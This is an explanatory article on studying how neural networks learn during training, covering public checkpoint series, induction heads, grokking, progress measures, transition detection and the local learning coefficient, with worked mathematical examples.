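# Using AI to analyse how neural networks learn during training

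## What training leaves to study, and what can be automated

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts these weights in many small steps until the program does its task well. The term "training dynamics" refers to how a network's weights, internal structures and behaviour change during training. Researchers study these changes by examining copies of the network saved at different moments. Because one network can contain more structure than a team of people can read, some researchers have begun to use other AI systems for parts of this work.

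### How a training run works

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives the full recipe for a family of language models of the same name, which makes them a convenient example. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The loss at that position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Before training, the probabilities are nearly even and the loss is close to $\log 50{,}000$, or about 10.8. If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69.

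For every weight $w$, calculus gives the rate at which the average loss $L$ would change if that weight moved a little. These rates together form the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight slightly downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Pythia uses Adam, a refinement that adapts the size for each weight. One step of Pythia's training averages the loss over 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and a run takes 143,000 steps. Every so often the training program saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, to disk. Developers keep checkpoints partly so that a crashed run can resume, and their use to science is close to a by-product.

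Nothing in this recipe specifies grammar. Yet the finished Pythia with a billion weights favours "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", so something inside it must track that the subject is plural. Its developers chose the architecture, data, loss and learning rate, and gradient steps set the weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The argument that risk compounds when developers build one poorly understood system on another starts from the same fact. During training, developers mostly watch the loss curve. Because it averages millions of predictions, it can barely move while one ability forms and another decays.

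### What there is to look at inside

As a network processes text, its layers produce intermediate numbers called activations. In the billion-weight Pythia model, each token has a list of 2,048 activations, and each of the 16 layers reads this list and adds to its values. A neuron is a unit within a layer that computes one activation. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Real neurons are rarely this specific, and many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For example, a previous-token head brings each position information about the token just before it.

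Because single neurons are poor units of analysis, researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations that may span many neurons. Refusal is a well-known example. Experimenters can push a chat model towards or away from refusing a request by adding or removing a particular direction in its activations, though Barez and colleagues caution that this does not mean the model represents refusal only there. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, an induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence.

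Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the usual set-up with sentences about landmarks. Suppose a network completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The experimenter runs the sentence again with one head's output set to zero, or replaced by the output that the same head gave for the Colosseum, and checks whether the network still produces "Paris". If it doesn't, the completion depended on that head, at least for that sentence. If it does, the head may still have contributed, since other components can sometimes make up for the missing one.

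A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that extracts candidate features automatically. It rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a combination of directions $d_i$ from a long learned list,

$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + \dots$$

with nearly all of the coefficients $z_i$ equal to zero. On the words "a blue bus" the sum might contain a direction for the colour, another for vehicles, and some others that are harder to name. The directions come without labels, so somebody still has to work out what each one stands for, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may play no causal part in what the network does.

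### Why the history matters

Researchers have mostly used these tools on finished networks. Saphra (2023, *Interpretability Creationism*, The Gradient) argued that this invites mistakes, and compared it to how Europeans once misunderstood the cuckoo. For centuries they thought the bird that raises a cuckoo's chick was a gracious host, and only an account of how the arrangement evolved showed that the bird was being tricked. A structure in a finished network might likewise be misread without knowing how it developed. It could be left over from early training, when language models behave much like n-gram models, which predict from the last few words alone, and persist after the network has stopped relying on it. Other structures might be side effects that never had a use, or might look weak only because a competing structure took over their function.

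Ablation is an imperfect way to separate the useful structures from the useless ones. Saphra grants that interventions help, but points out that they put the network into states it never encountered in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the component matters. Barez and colleagues add a narrower point that seems hard to dispute: ablating a component in the final network shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not whether the ability arose because the component formed.

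Her main example concerns syntax. Words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical tree also have similar representations in language models. This could be because the models process sentences hierarchically, or just because words like "football" and "match" often appear together. Evidence from training helps to decide between these explanations. Networks encode mostly local information early in training, and they learn long-distance dependencies more easily when they can build them out of short familiar phrases, as we would expect if learning is hierarchical.

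A case from Saphra's own research is more persuasive. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), and the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. Runs might have got trapped in different regions, or one cluster might have consisted of slow runs that would eventually have joined the other. The finished networks could not show which explanation was right, so the team looked at several checkpoints. Networks central to either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed to the better one. The essay gives examples but doesn't measure how often readings of finished networks are wrong. Saphra also accepts that simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no history, and that watching a run does not by itself establish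 causes. She advises repeating any analysis on several intermediate checkpoints.

A more ambitious programme started in July of the same year. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed to explain a network through the sequence of abrupt changes in which its structure forms, much as embryology explains an organism. They took their mathematics from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. The quantity now known as the local learning coefficient comes from this theory. In *Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland (2023) described the aim as building tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities". In a comment under the founding post, Hoogland said that the emphasis on such transitions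 was the main difference from Saphra's proposal.

That emphasis is also the programme's greatest vulnerability. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged this and listed ways the programme could fail. Most important structure might form gradually, or transitions might be so frequent that nobody could sort them. A transition might involve nearly the whole network, which would leave researchers with the original problem each time. Or the pieces might be too isolated from one another to explain the finished model. They also conceded that the theory's transitions occur in a probability distribution over weights, while a training run follows one path through the weights, and that the link between the two was a conjecture. The programme's name is now also used more broadly than the theory, as when Kendiukhov applies "developmental interpretability" to any study of how mechanisms form, evolve and stabilise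 during training.

### The checkpoints anyone can download

All of this requires copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, and few were public before 2023. Biderman and colleagues counted as few as 2 public checkpoints for some models in OPT, Meta's open family, and 8 for BLOOM. Pythia provides 154 for each of its 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. One is from before training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every thousandth step. All the models saw their data in the same order, and a tool reconstructs exactly which text was used at each step, so a researcher can link a change between two checkpoints to the text the network was trained on in between.

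The close spacing of the early checkpoints matters, and they may still be too far apart. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that the part of Pythia that converts activations into token scores reorganises between roughly step 512 and step 1,600. The public series has only two checkpoints in that interval, at steps 512 and 1,000.

The other series that researchers use heavily is OLMo, from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest generation, with the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The release covers the main training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and also the later stages, missing from Pythia, in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason at length. However, Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000. At about 4 million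 tokens a step, that gap covers the first 4 billion tokens, by which point several circuits have begun to form in Pythia.

With only one run per model, a result could also be due to luck. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, each with a different seed, and released about 7,000 checkpoints. The course of training was mostly alike across seeds. The exceptions were two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, in which the loss spiked suddenly. Individual answers varied more than averages did. On two multiple-choice tests, agreement between copies of the same model with different seeds was about 0.5 for most of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Claims about when an ability appears are therefore better supported than claims about how a particular run answers a particular question.

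| Series | Public checkpoints | Main gap | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M–12B weights | 154 per model | One run per model in the original release | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias, 14M–410M | 154 per run, ten seeds per size | Nothing above 410M | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | All stages, including later training | None between steps 0 and 1,000 | Ettinger and colleagues; He and colleagues |
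| TinyLlama | From step 5,000 | The first 10 billion tokens | He and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | Every 40,000 steps | About 94 billion tokens between copies | He and colleagues |

Outsiders get nothing comparable for the most capable commercial models. Many companies that release "open-weight" models publish the final weights but withhold the training data. Ettinger and colleagues note that the developer of Qwen 3 32B did not even release the base model, the version from before the later training stages. Companies that only sell access withhold the weights too. Outsiders could in principle train their own substitute, but training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors. Its makers put the cost at $2.75 million for one run, excluding failed ideas. Nearly everything public about training dynamics therefore comes from networks well behind the frontier, and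 only people inside the companies can check how much of it applies to their most capable models.

### Three degrees of automation

In the simplest kind of automation, a program computes the same measurement at every checkpoint. People choose the measurement and interpret the results. Most studies of training work this way. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested how the smallest Pythia handles ambiguous words at all 154 checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models to compare the order in which abilities emerge.

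A program of this sort will repeat a badly chosen measurement as faithfully as a good one. Many studies date an ability by the moment the network's output becomes correct. He and colleagues showed how that can mislead. The score of a token $v$ is the product $h \cdot w_v$ of the network's last activations $h$ and a row of weights $w_v$ that belongs to the token. Training changes both factors. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are their values at a later checkpoint, the score has changed by

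$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

The first term on the right is zero if the activations stayed the same, and the second is zero if the token's weights did. The output shows only their sum. At step 1,000, the Pythia model with a billion weights still scores "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the team kept those activations but swapped in the token weights from the end of training, "are" scored higher. A simple classifier trained on the activations could also tell singular subjects from plural ones before the network's output reflected the difference. In small models trained for the purpose, raising the learning rate for the token weights alone closed this gap sooner and left the final loss almost unchanged. The team trained each of these models only once, and a classifier can find information that the network never uses. Still,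 the result is a good reason to distrust dates early in training that are based on outputs.

At the next degree of automation, a language model writes explanations of what a program has measured. Given passages on which a feature is active, it might propose "names of rivers", and people or other programs then test the proposal. At the highest degree, an agent, which is a language model equipped with tools, chooses the experiments. It forms a hypothesis, decides what to ablate, reads the result and decides what to try next. Developers have so far tried such agents mostly on networks that have finished training, while people have designed and run most studies of training.

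The two higher degrees are attractive because there is so much to inspect. He and colleagues extracted 24,576 features from a single weight matrix of a billion-weight model and followed them over 32 checkpoints, so inspecting every feature at every checkpoint would mean looking at about 786,000 cases. Barez and colleagues list researchers' time among the main resources this kind of analysis requires, and the networks that people most want to understand are far larger.

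## Detecting sudden changes during training

A loss curve is an average, so it can fall smoothly even when a network learns each of its skills in one abrupt step, if those steps come at different times. Researchers therefore need measurements finer than the total loss to find transitions, which are changes that are fast compared with the rest of training. So far people have designed these measurements themselves.

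### How steps add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. Each is a fact or skill that the network either has or lacks, and some are useful far more often than others. The $k$-th most common skill helps with a share $p_k$ of all predictions, where

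$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the frequencies fall off. They also suppose that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to $1/p_k$, so common skills come first.

To see what follows, set $\alpha = 1$, which makes $p_k$ about $0.61/k^2$. Let every prediction depend on exactly one skill, and let it cost 1 unit of loss until the network learns that skill and nothing afterwards. If the network learns the first skill at step 100, it learns the second at step 400, the third at step 900 and the tenth at step 10,000. Someone who followed only the predictions that need the tenth skill would see their loss drop from 1 to 0. In the average over all predictions, the same event moves the loss from 0.064 to 0.058. The hundredth skill, at step 1,000,000, lowers the average by 0.00006. After $n$ skills the remaining loss is about $0.61/n$, and since $n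 = \sqrt{S/100}$ at step $S$,

$$L(S) \approx \frac{0.61}{n} = \frac{6.1}{\sqrt{S}}$$

This is a smooth power law, although every skill arrived in a single step.

Michaud and colleagues reproduced the effect in a real network by training it on 500 small tasks at once. Each input was a string of 100 bits with a marker for the task, and the network had to say whether an odd number of that task's three chosen bits were 1. The loss on each task stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the total loss fell smoothly. But they had built this data to satisfy their assumptions, and the results on ordinary text were less clear. When they compared finished Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens draw on many skills, and concede that it might be simpler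 to treat learning as smooth. A weakness of the many-skills explanation is that enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

They also tried to count the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, reasoning that tokens relying on the same part of the network would affect the same weights. If the theory was right, the group sizes should have followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but only a weak test of it. The assumption about learning times looks more doubtful. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts well how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The theory is still used, and *Data-Constrained Language Model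 Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law from it for training on limited text, where repeated passes over the same data supply no new rare skills.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The detector that takes the least compute is the slope of the loss curve. A transition large enough to move the average loss makes it fall faster than it did just before. Most transitions are far too small for that, so, as Barez and colleagues warn, a steady slope is not evidence that none occurred.

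Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models through training at Anthropic and traced a bump in the loss to the formation of induction heads. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. A previous-token head in an early layer has already recorded, at the position of "Dursley", that the preceding token was "Mrs". An induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, so it finds "Dursley" and raises the probability that the model will predict it next. This mechanism works for any pair of tokens. The team identified induction heads by running the models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help.

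The paper measures in-context learning, the ability this supports, as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. General improvement in English lowers the loss at both positions, so the subtraction removes much of its effect and leaves the benefit of the extra context. The score is negative when context helps, but the paper mostly omits the minus sign. A score of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), with the sign omitted, means that the network typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

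In every model with more than one layer, the score's size rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the bump also appeared then, the only place where the loss curve steepened instead of flattening. At Pythia's batch size, this window would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400, which includes one public checkpoint. Models with a single layer showed none of these changes, as expected if the circuit needs one head to use another's output.

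Events that coincide need not cause one another. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, and they point out that something more general, such as heads becoming able to work in sequence at all, could have produced both the induction heads and the better use of context. They therefore tried to move the transition. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each position up to it. They altered the architecture so that each key mixed in the key from one position earlier:

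$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the number $s$, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. Each key then carries information about the preceding token, so an induction head no longer depends on a head in an earlier layer. With this change, single-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

This is good evidence that induction is sufficient for a large part of the jump, though it does not rule out other contributions in a large model. In small models made only of attention layers, ablating (removing) the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning. Ablation results were suggestive in small models with other kinds of layers, and the team ran no ablations on its full-scale models. For those, it relied on examples, such as a head in a 13-billion-weight model that copied random sequences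 but also attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also reports a sudden drop in loss on a controlled task, just as induction circuits formed. Heads in the first layer had helped to lower the loss early in training, but by the end, cutting their direct connection to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Barez and colleagues add that many of the individual heads in such experiments developed gradually, and that the jump came from their combined effect. An overall measure can therefore change smoothly while its parts change abruptly, or the reverse. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that induction heads can later turn into heads of another type, which then contribute most to the model's performance when a prompt contains worked examples of a task. The score may therefore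 stay at 0.4 while the mechanism behind it changes.

### Looking below the average

A metric for one ability detects changes only in that ability, while the loss on individual tokens can also reveal changes that nobody thought to measure. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, Olsson and colleagues found that during the transition the loss fell on "leys" in "the Dursleys", a name that had already appeared in the text, but rose on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". The total loss hides both changes because it adds them together.

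Barez and colleagues summarise a study by Chang and colleagues (2024), which examined learning curves for a million tokens across five training runs. Networks learned frequent tokens, and tokens in short common phrases, earlier and with less variation between runs. Some tokens had sudden rises or falls in loss at the same points in every run, so those changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

Researchers can also look for moments when several measurements change together. In 2023 Hu and colleagues fitted hidden Markov models to metrics recorded during training. These models treat a run as switching, with fixed probabilities, between a few unobserved states that each have typical metric values. The fitted model divides the run into phases, and each switch is a candidate transition. The method requires no theory of what the network is learning, but it will also divide a gradual run into discrete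 states, so each switch needs further investigation before it can be reported as a finding. Estimates of the local learning coefficient can also mark out stages.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, went further and split the loss on each token. Their method, POLCA, starts from the fact that one token may depend on several skills, each learned through movement in a different direction in weight space. It first picks a set of directions $b$, those in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. Between two checkpoints the weights move by $\Delta w$, and POLCA credits direction $b$ with this much of the change in loss on example $x$:

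$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx (g_x \cdot b)(\Delta w \cdot b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,(\Delta w \cdot b)^2$$

Here $g_x$ is the gradient of the loss on that example and $\lambda$ is the curvature along $b$. Summing over the run gives each example one learning curve per direction. A clustering program groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, and the examples in each group may share a skill.

In a test on a small network learning to add three-digit numbers, where the relevant skills were known, clustering ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit in the answer but missed carrying. Carries made up at most 51% of any of those clusters, compared with 97% of the best POLCA cluster. About 36% of POLCA's clusters had their sharpest change after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves. On a 40-million-weight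 network trained on Wikipedia, POLCA's clusters included predictions of "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Two other clusters separated phrases that rename a noun from similar-looking items in a list.

The 97% describes only the best cluster, and a method that produces more clusters has more chances to produce a pure one. Before clustering, the team also dropped about half the tokens for each direction because their loss along it had risen. Every curve has a point of sharpest change, so the 36% reflects when the changes came, not whether they were abrupt. Nobody knows the true skills in the Wikipedia network, where simple rules proposed labels and people chose the final ones. Kangaslahti and colleagues say that the curvature calculations and closely spaced checkpoints would be hard to scale to larger models. Still, POLCA has the clearest test so far of finding transitions nobody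 had thought to look for, because carrying was a real skill that the ordinary curves had missed.

### Grokking and the first progress measures

In 2022, Power and colleagues described small networks that fitted their training examples perfectly, failed on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly succeeded. They called this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside one such network during this delay.

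A one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models, was trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (100 + 50 gives 37). The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Training used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient of the loss offsets it. Accuracy soon reached 100% on the training pairs, but rose to nearly 100% on the rest only after about 10,000 passes over the training data.

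The finished network adds by rotation, like moving a hand around a clock face. It turns each number $a$ into the sine and cosine of an angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for a few values of $k$, the frequencies. The middle of the network combines the angles of the two inputs, $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, with the identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

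$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

The final layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which all equal 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough, because at frequency 14 an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, almost the same as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer. Ablation supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

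Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are numbers computed from a network's internals to track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the five key frequencies from the output, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies, and it stays low as long as the network can rely on memorized answers.

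For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training data, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. From then until about pass 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose because the network was coming to rely on the circuit even for pairs it had memorised. Restricted loss began to fall during the same period. Test loss dropped sharply only in the third phase, which lasted until about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The sudden improvement in performance therefore came at the end of a gradual change inside the network. The network never grokked without weight decay or something similar, and the delay disappeared when there was enough training data.

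Defining the progress measures took a great deal of manual analysis of a trained network, and the measures gave no way to calculate beforehand when the jump would come. They also depend on the right mathematical description. Networks learn modular multiplication too, but their weights had seemed to contain every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to the way the weights were analysed. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if every number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, or 5. Described this way, the network uses a few clean frequencies, as it does for addition. A progress measure built on the wrong description could have missed the circuit throughout training. Even for addition, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm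 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings had led to different circuits.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and explains the outcome by how strongly weight decay penalises each. According to Barez and colleagues, this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data.

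### From small puzzles to language models

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so there is no clear point at which they have memorised the training set and begin to generalise. Even on arithmetic, models can fail to generalise after prolonged training. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), accuracy reached about 98% on familiar kinds of problem but stayed at zero on held-out kinds. Barez and colleagues conclude that the quantitative results on grokking have not carried over to large-scale training.

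Attempts to find something like grokking in language-model pretraining have had to redefine it. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) counts a passage as memorised once its loss is low and stable, then looks for later gains on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the study fine-tuned its models before testing them, so the delay between memorisation and those gains might not come from pretraining. They also object that the study had no held-out set comparable to the one in classical grokking.

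Their own substitute uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a short phrase. They trained models of 35 to 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and divided the pairs by whether either version of the phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five grammatical phenomena, the models reached 80% accuracy on the "seen" pairs before the "unseen" ones. Random divisions of the same sizes rarely produced such a large lag. But the lag could still be due to word frequency, since phrases found in the text may consist of more common words, which Chang's curves show networks learn early. The team also kept only phenomena with a statistically significant lag, though this excluded just one of six candidates. The result supports a delay between familiar and unfamiliar phrases in small models, but not the long plateau and sudden success seen in modular addition.

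The finding from grokking that has generalised best is that internal structure forms before performance improves. Barez and colleagues cite a study of models that fill in missing words, in which attention patterns that follow grammar formed during a sharp drop in loss, before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance on those facts was still flat. Researchers found nearly all of these signs by looking back over finished runs, which does not establish whether the signs could give advance warning.

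### Are the jumps only in the metric?

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many reported jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the network gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it will get 0.1% of answers right. With a probability of 0.8 per token, that rises to 11%, and with 0.95, to about 60%. A graph of correct answers shows a sharp rise from near zero, while the loss per token has fallen steadily from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05.

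They targeted claims that abilities emerge suddenly as models get larger, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. It explains some reported jumps but not all, because some appear in continuous measurements. Barez and colleagues cite several studies that found sharp changes in such metrics, including one by Du and colleagues (2024). Kendiukhov also concludes from this literature that a model's training loss predicts these abilities better than its size does, and that performance on a hard task stays at chance level until the loss is low enough.

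The induction-head transition is the strongest counterexample because it doesn't depend on a pass/fail threshold. The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, and the bump is visible in the loss itself. In modular addition, the test loss also fell abruptly, along with the errors. Curves for single tokens are weaker evidence when they come from one run. Michaud and colleagues accepted that some of their sharpest examples might be noise, and that averaging over several random seeds could make a sudden change look gradual. In Chang's curves, the same sudden changes recurred across five runs, which partly addresses this concern.

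## Measuring how tightly training has constrained a network

Nanda and colleagues could define their progress measures only after working out how the finished network adds. Nobody has such an explanation for most of what a language model learns. A program can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) without one, from a checkpoint and some data. The LLC measures how many directions in weight space the data constrain near a trained solution. When a new circuit forms, the loss should begin to depend on weights that didn't affect it before, so the LLC should rise whatever the circuit does.

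### Counting the constraints

The idea comes from Sumio Watanabe's work on singular learning theory. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. Only the product matters, so $a=2, b=3$ gives the same function as $a=1, b=6$. Many weights in a neural network can change together in this way without any effect, so the number of weights is a misleading measure of the network's complexity. It is a sensible measure in classical statistics, which assumes that every setting of the weights gives a different function.

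Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a replacement in terms of volume. Take a trained setting at a minimum of the loss, and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum. As $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, the volume $V$ of this set shrinks roughly as a power of it,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. (Some cases have an extra logarithmic factor, which changes much more slowly.) If $\lambda$ is large, little volume remains once the tolerance is tight, so the data leave the weights little freedom.

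Suppose a network has two weights, and let $u$ and $v$ be their displacements from the trained values. If the loss rises as $u^2+v^2$, the settings that raise it by at most $\varepsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The disc's area is $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$, and making $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller also makes the area 100 times smaller.

If the loss rises as $(u+v)^2$ instead, the data constrain only the sum of the two weights, so raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The settings within $\varepsilon$ now form a strip of width $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ along the line $u+v=0$. The strip's length depends only on the size of the neighbourhood we consider, so its area shrinks as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$.

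A direction can also be constrained weakly. Where the loss rises as $u^4$, the weight can move by $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ either way. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ that is 0.1, compared with 0.01 where the loss rises as $u^2$. This direction contributes 1/4 to the LLC, and a direction with no effect on the loss contributes 0. Contributions from separate terms add, so $u^2+v^4$ gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Curvature, the second derivative of the loss, is zero both at the minimum of $u^4$ and in a direction with no effect, so it cannot distinguish the two.

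If all $d$ weights of a network were constrained in the ordinary quadratic way, $\lambda$ would be $d/2$. Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify an acceptable setting of the weights each time an already small tolerance is halved.

### How to estimate it

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the trained weights at random and see how much the loss rises. Their procedure starts at the checkpoint $w^*$ and repeats a noisy version of a training step:

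$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[\,n\beta\,\nabla L(w) + \gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

The gradient $\nabla L$, computed on a small batch of data, pulls the weights towards lower loss. The term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and $\xi$ is fresh random noise. The step size is $\eta$, the number of examples is $n$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise. Theory recommends $\beta = 1/\log n$. After discarding an initial stretch of steps, the program averages the loss over the rest, subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, and scales the difference:

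$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big[\,\overline{L(w)} - L(w^*)\Big]$$

With 5,475 examples, $n\beta$ is about 636, so an average rise of 0.1 in the loss would give an estimate of about 64.

The scaling makes the result agree with the hand calculations. Ideally, the noisy steps visit each setting with probability proportional to $e^{-\tau K}$, where $K$ is the rise in loss and $\tau = n\beta$. For $K=u^2$, this distribution is a bell curve with variance $1/(2\tau)$, so the average of $K$ is $1/(2\tau)$, and multiplying by $\tau$ gives 1/2. For $K=u^4$, the same calculation gives 1/4.

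In practice, the estimate depends on the data used to compute the loss, the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the step size, and how many steps are run and discarded. It also depends on the units of the weights. Lau and colleagues prove that the true LLC stays the same under any smooth change of variables, but the estimator adds noise of the same scale to every weight, whether that weight is usually near 0.001 or near 1. The theory also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true halfway through training. If nearby weights give a lower loss, the noisy steps may find them, and the estimate can be negative.

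Lau and colleagues report that the estimator was accurate in simple linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the correct value is known from theory. In an image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses had fallen to nearly zero.

### Stages in small transformers

Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect sudden changes. It concerns Bayesian inference, which maintains a probability for every weight setting and updates it as examples arrive. The probability of a whole region of similar settings is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

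$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. The simpler region is more probable until about 43,000 examples, after which the more accurate one is. The switch is abrupt: a thousand examples before it, the simpler region is more than 8,000 times as probable as the other, and a thousand examples after it, the more accurate region is favoured by about the same factor. This remains an analogy for networks trained by gradient steps.

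Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the analogy to two small networks. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, built only from attention layers. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned regression. Each of its prompts contained pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. The team estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary between stages wherever it levelled off. They looked for what had changed in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

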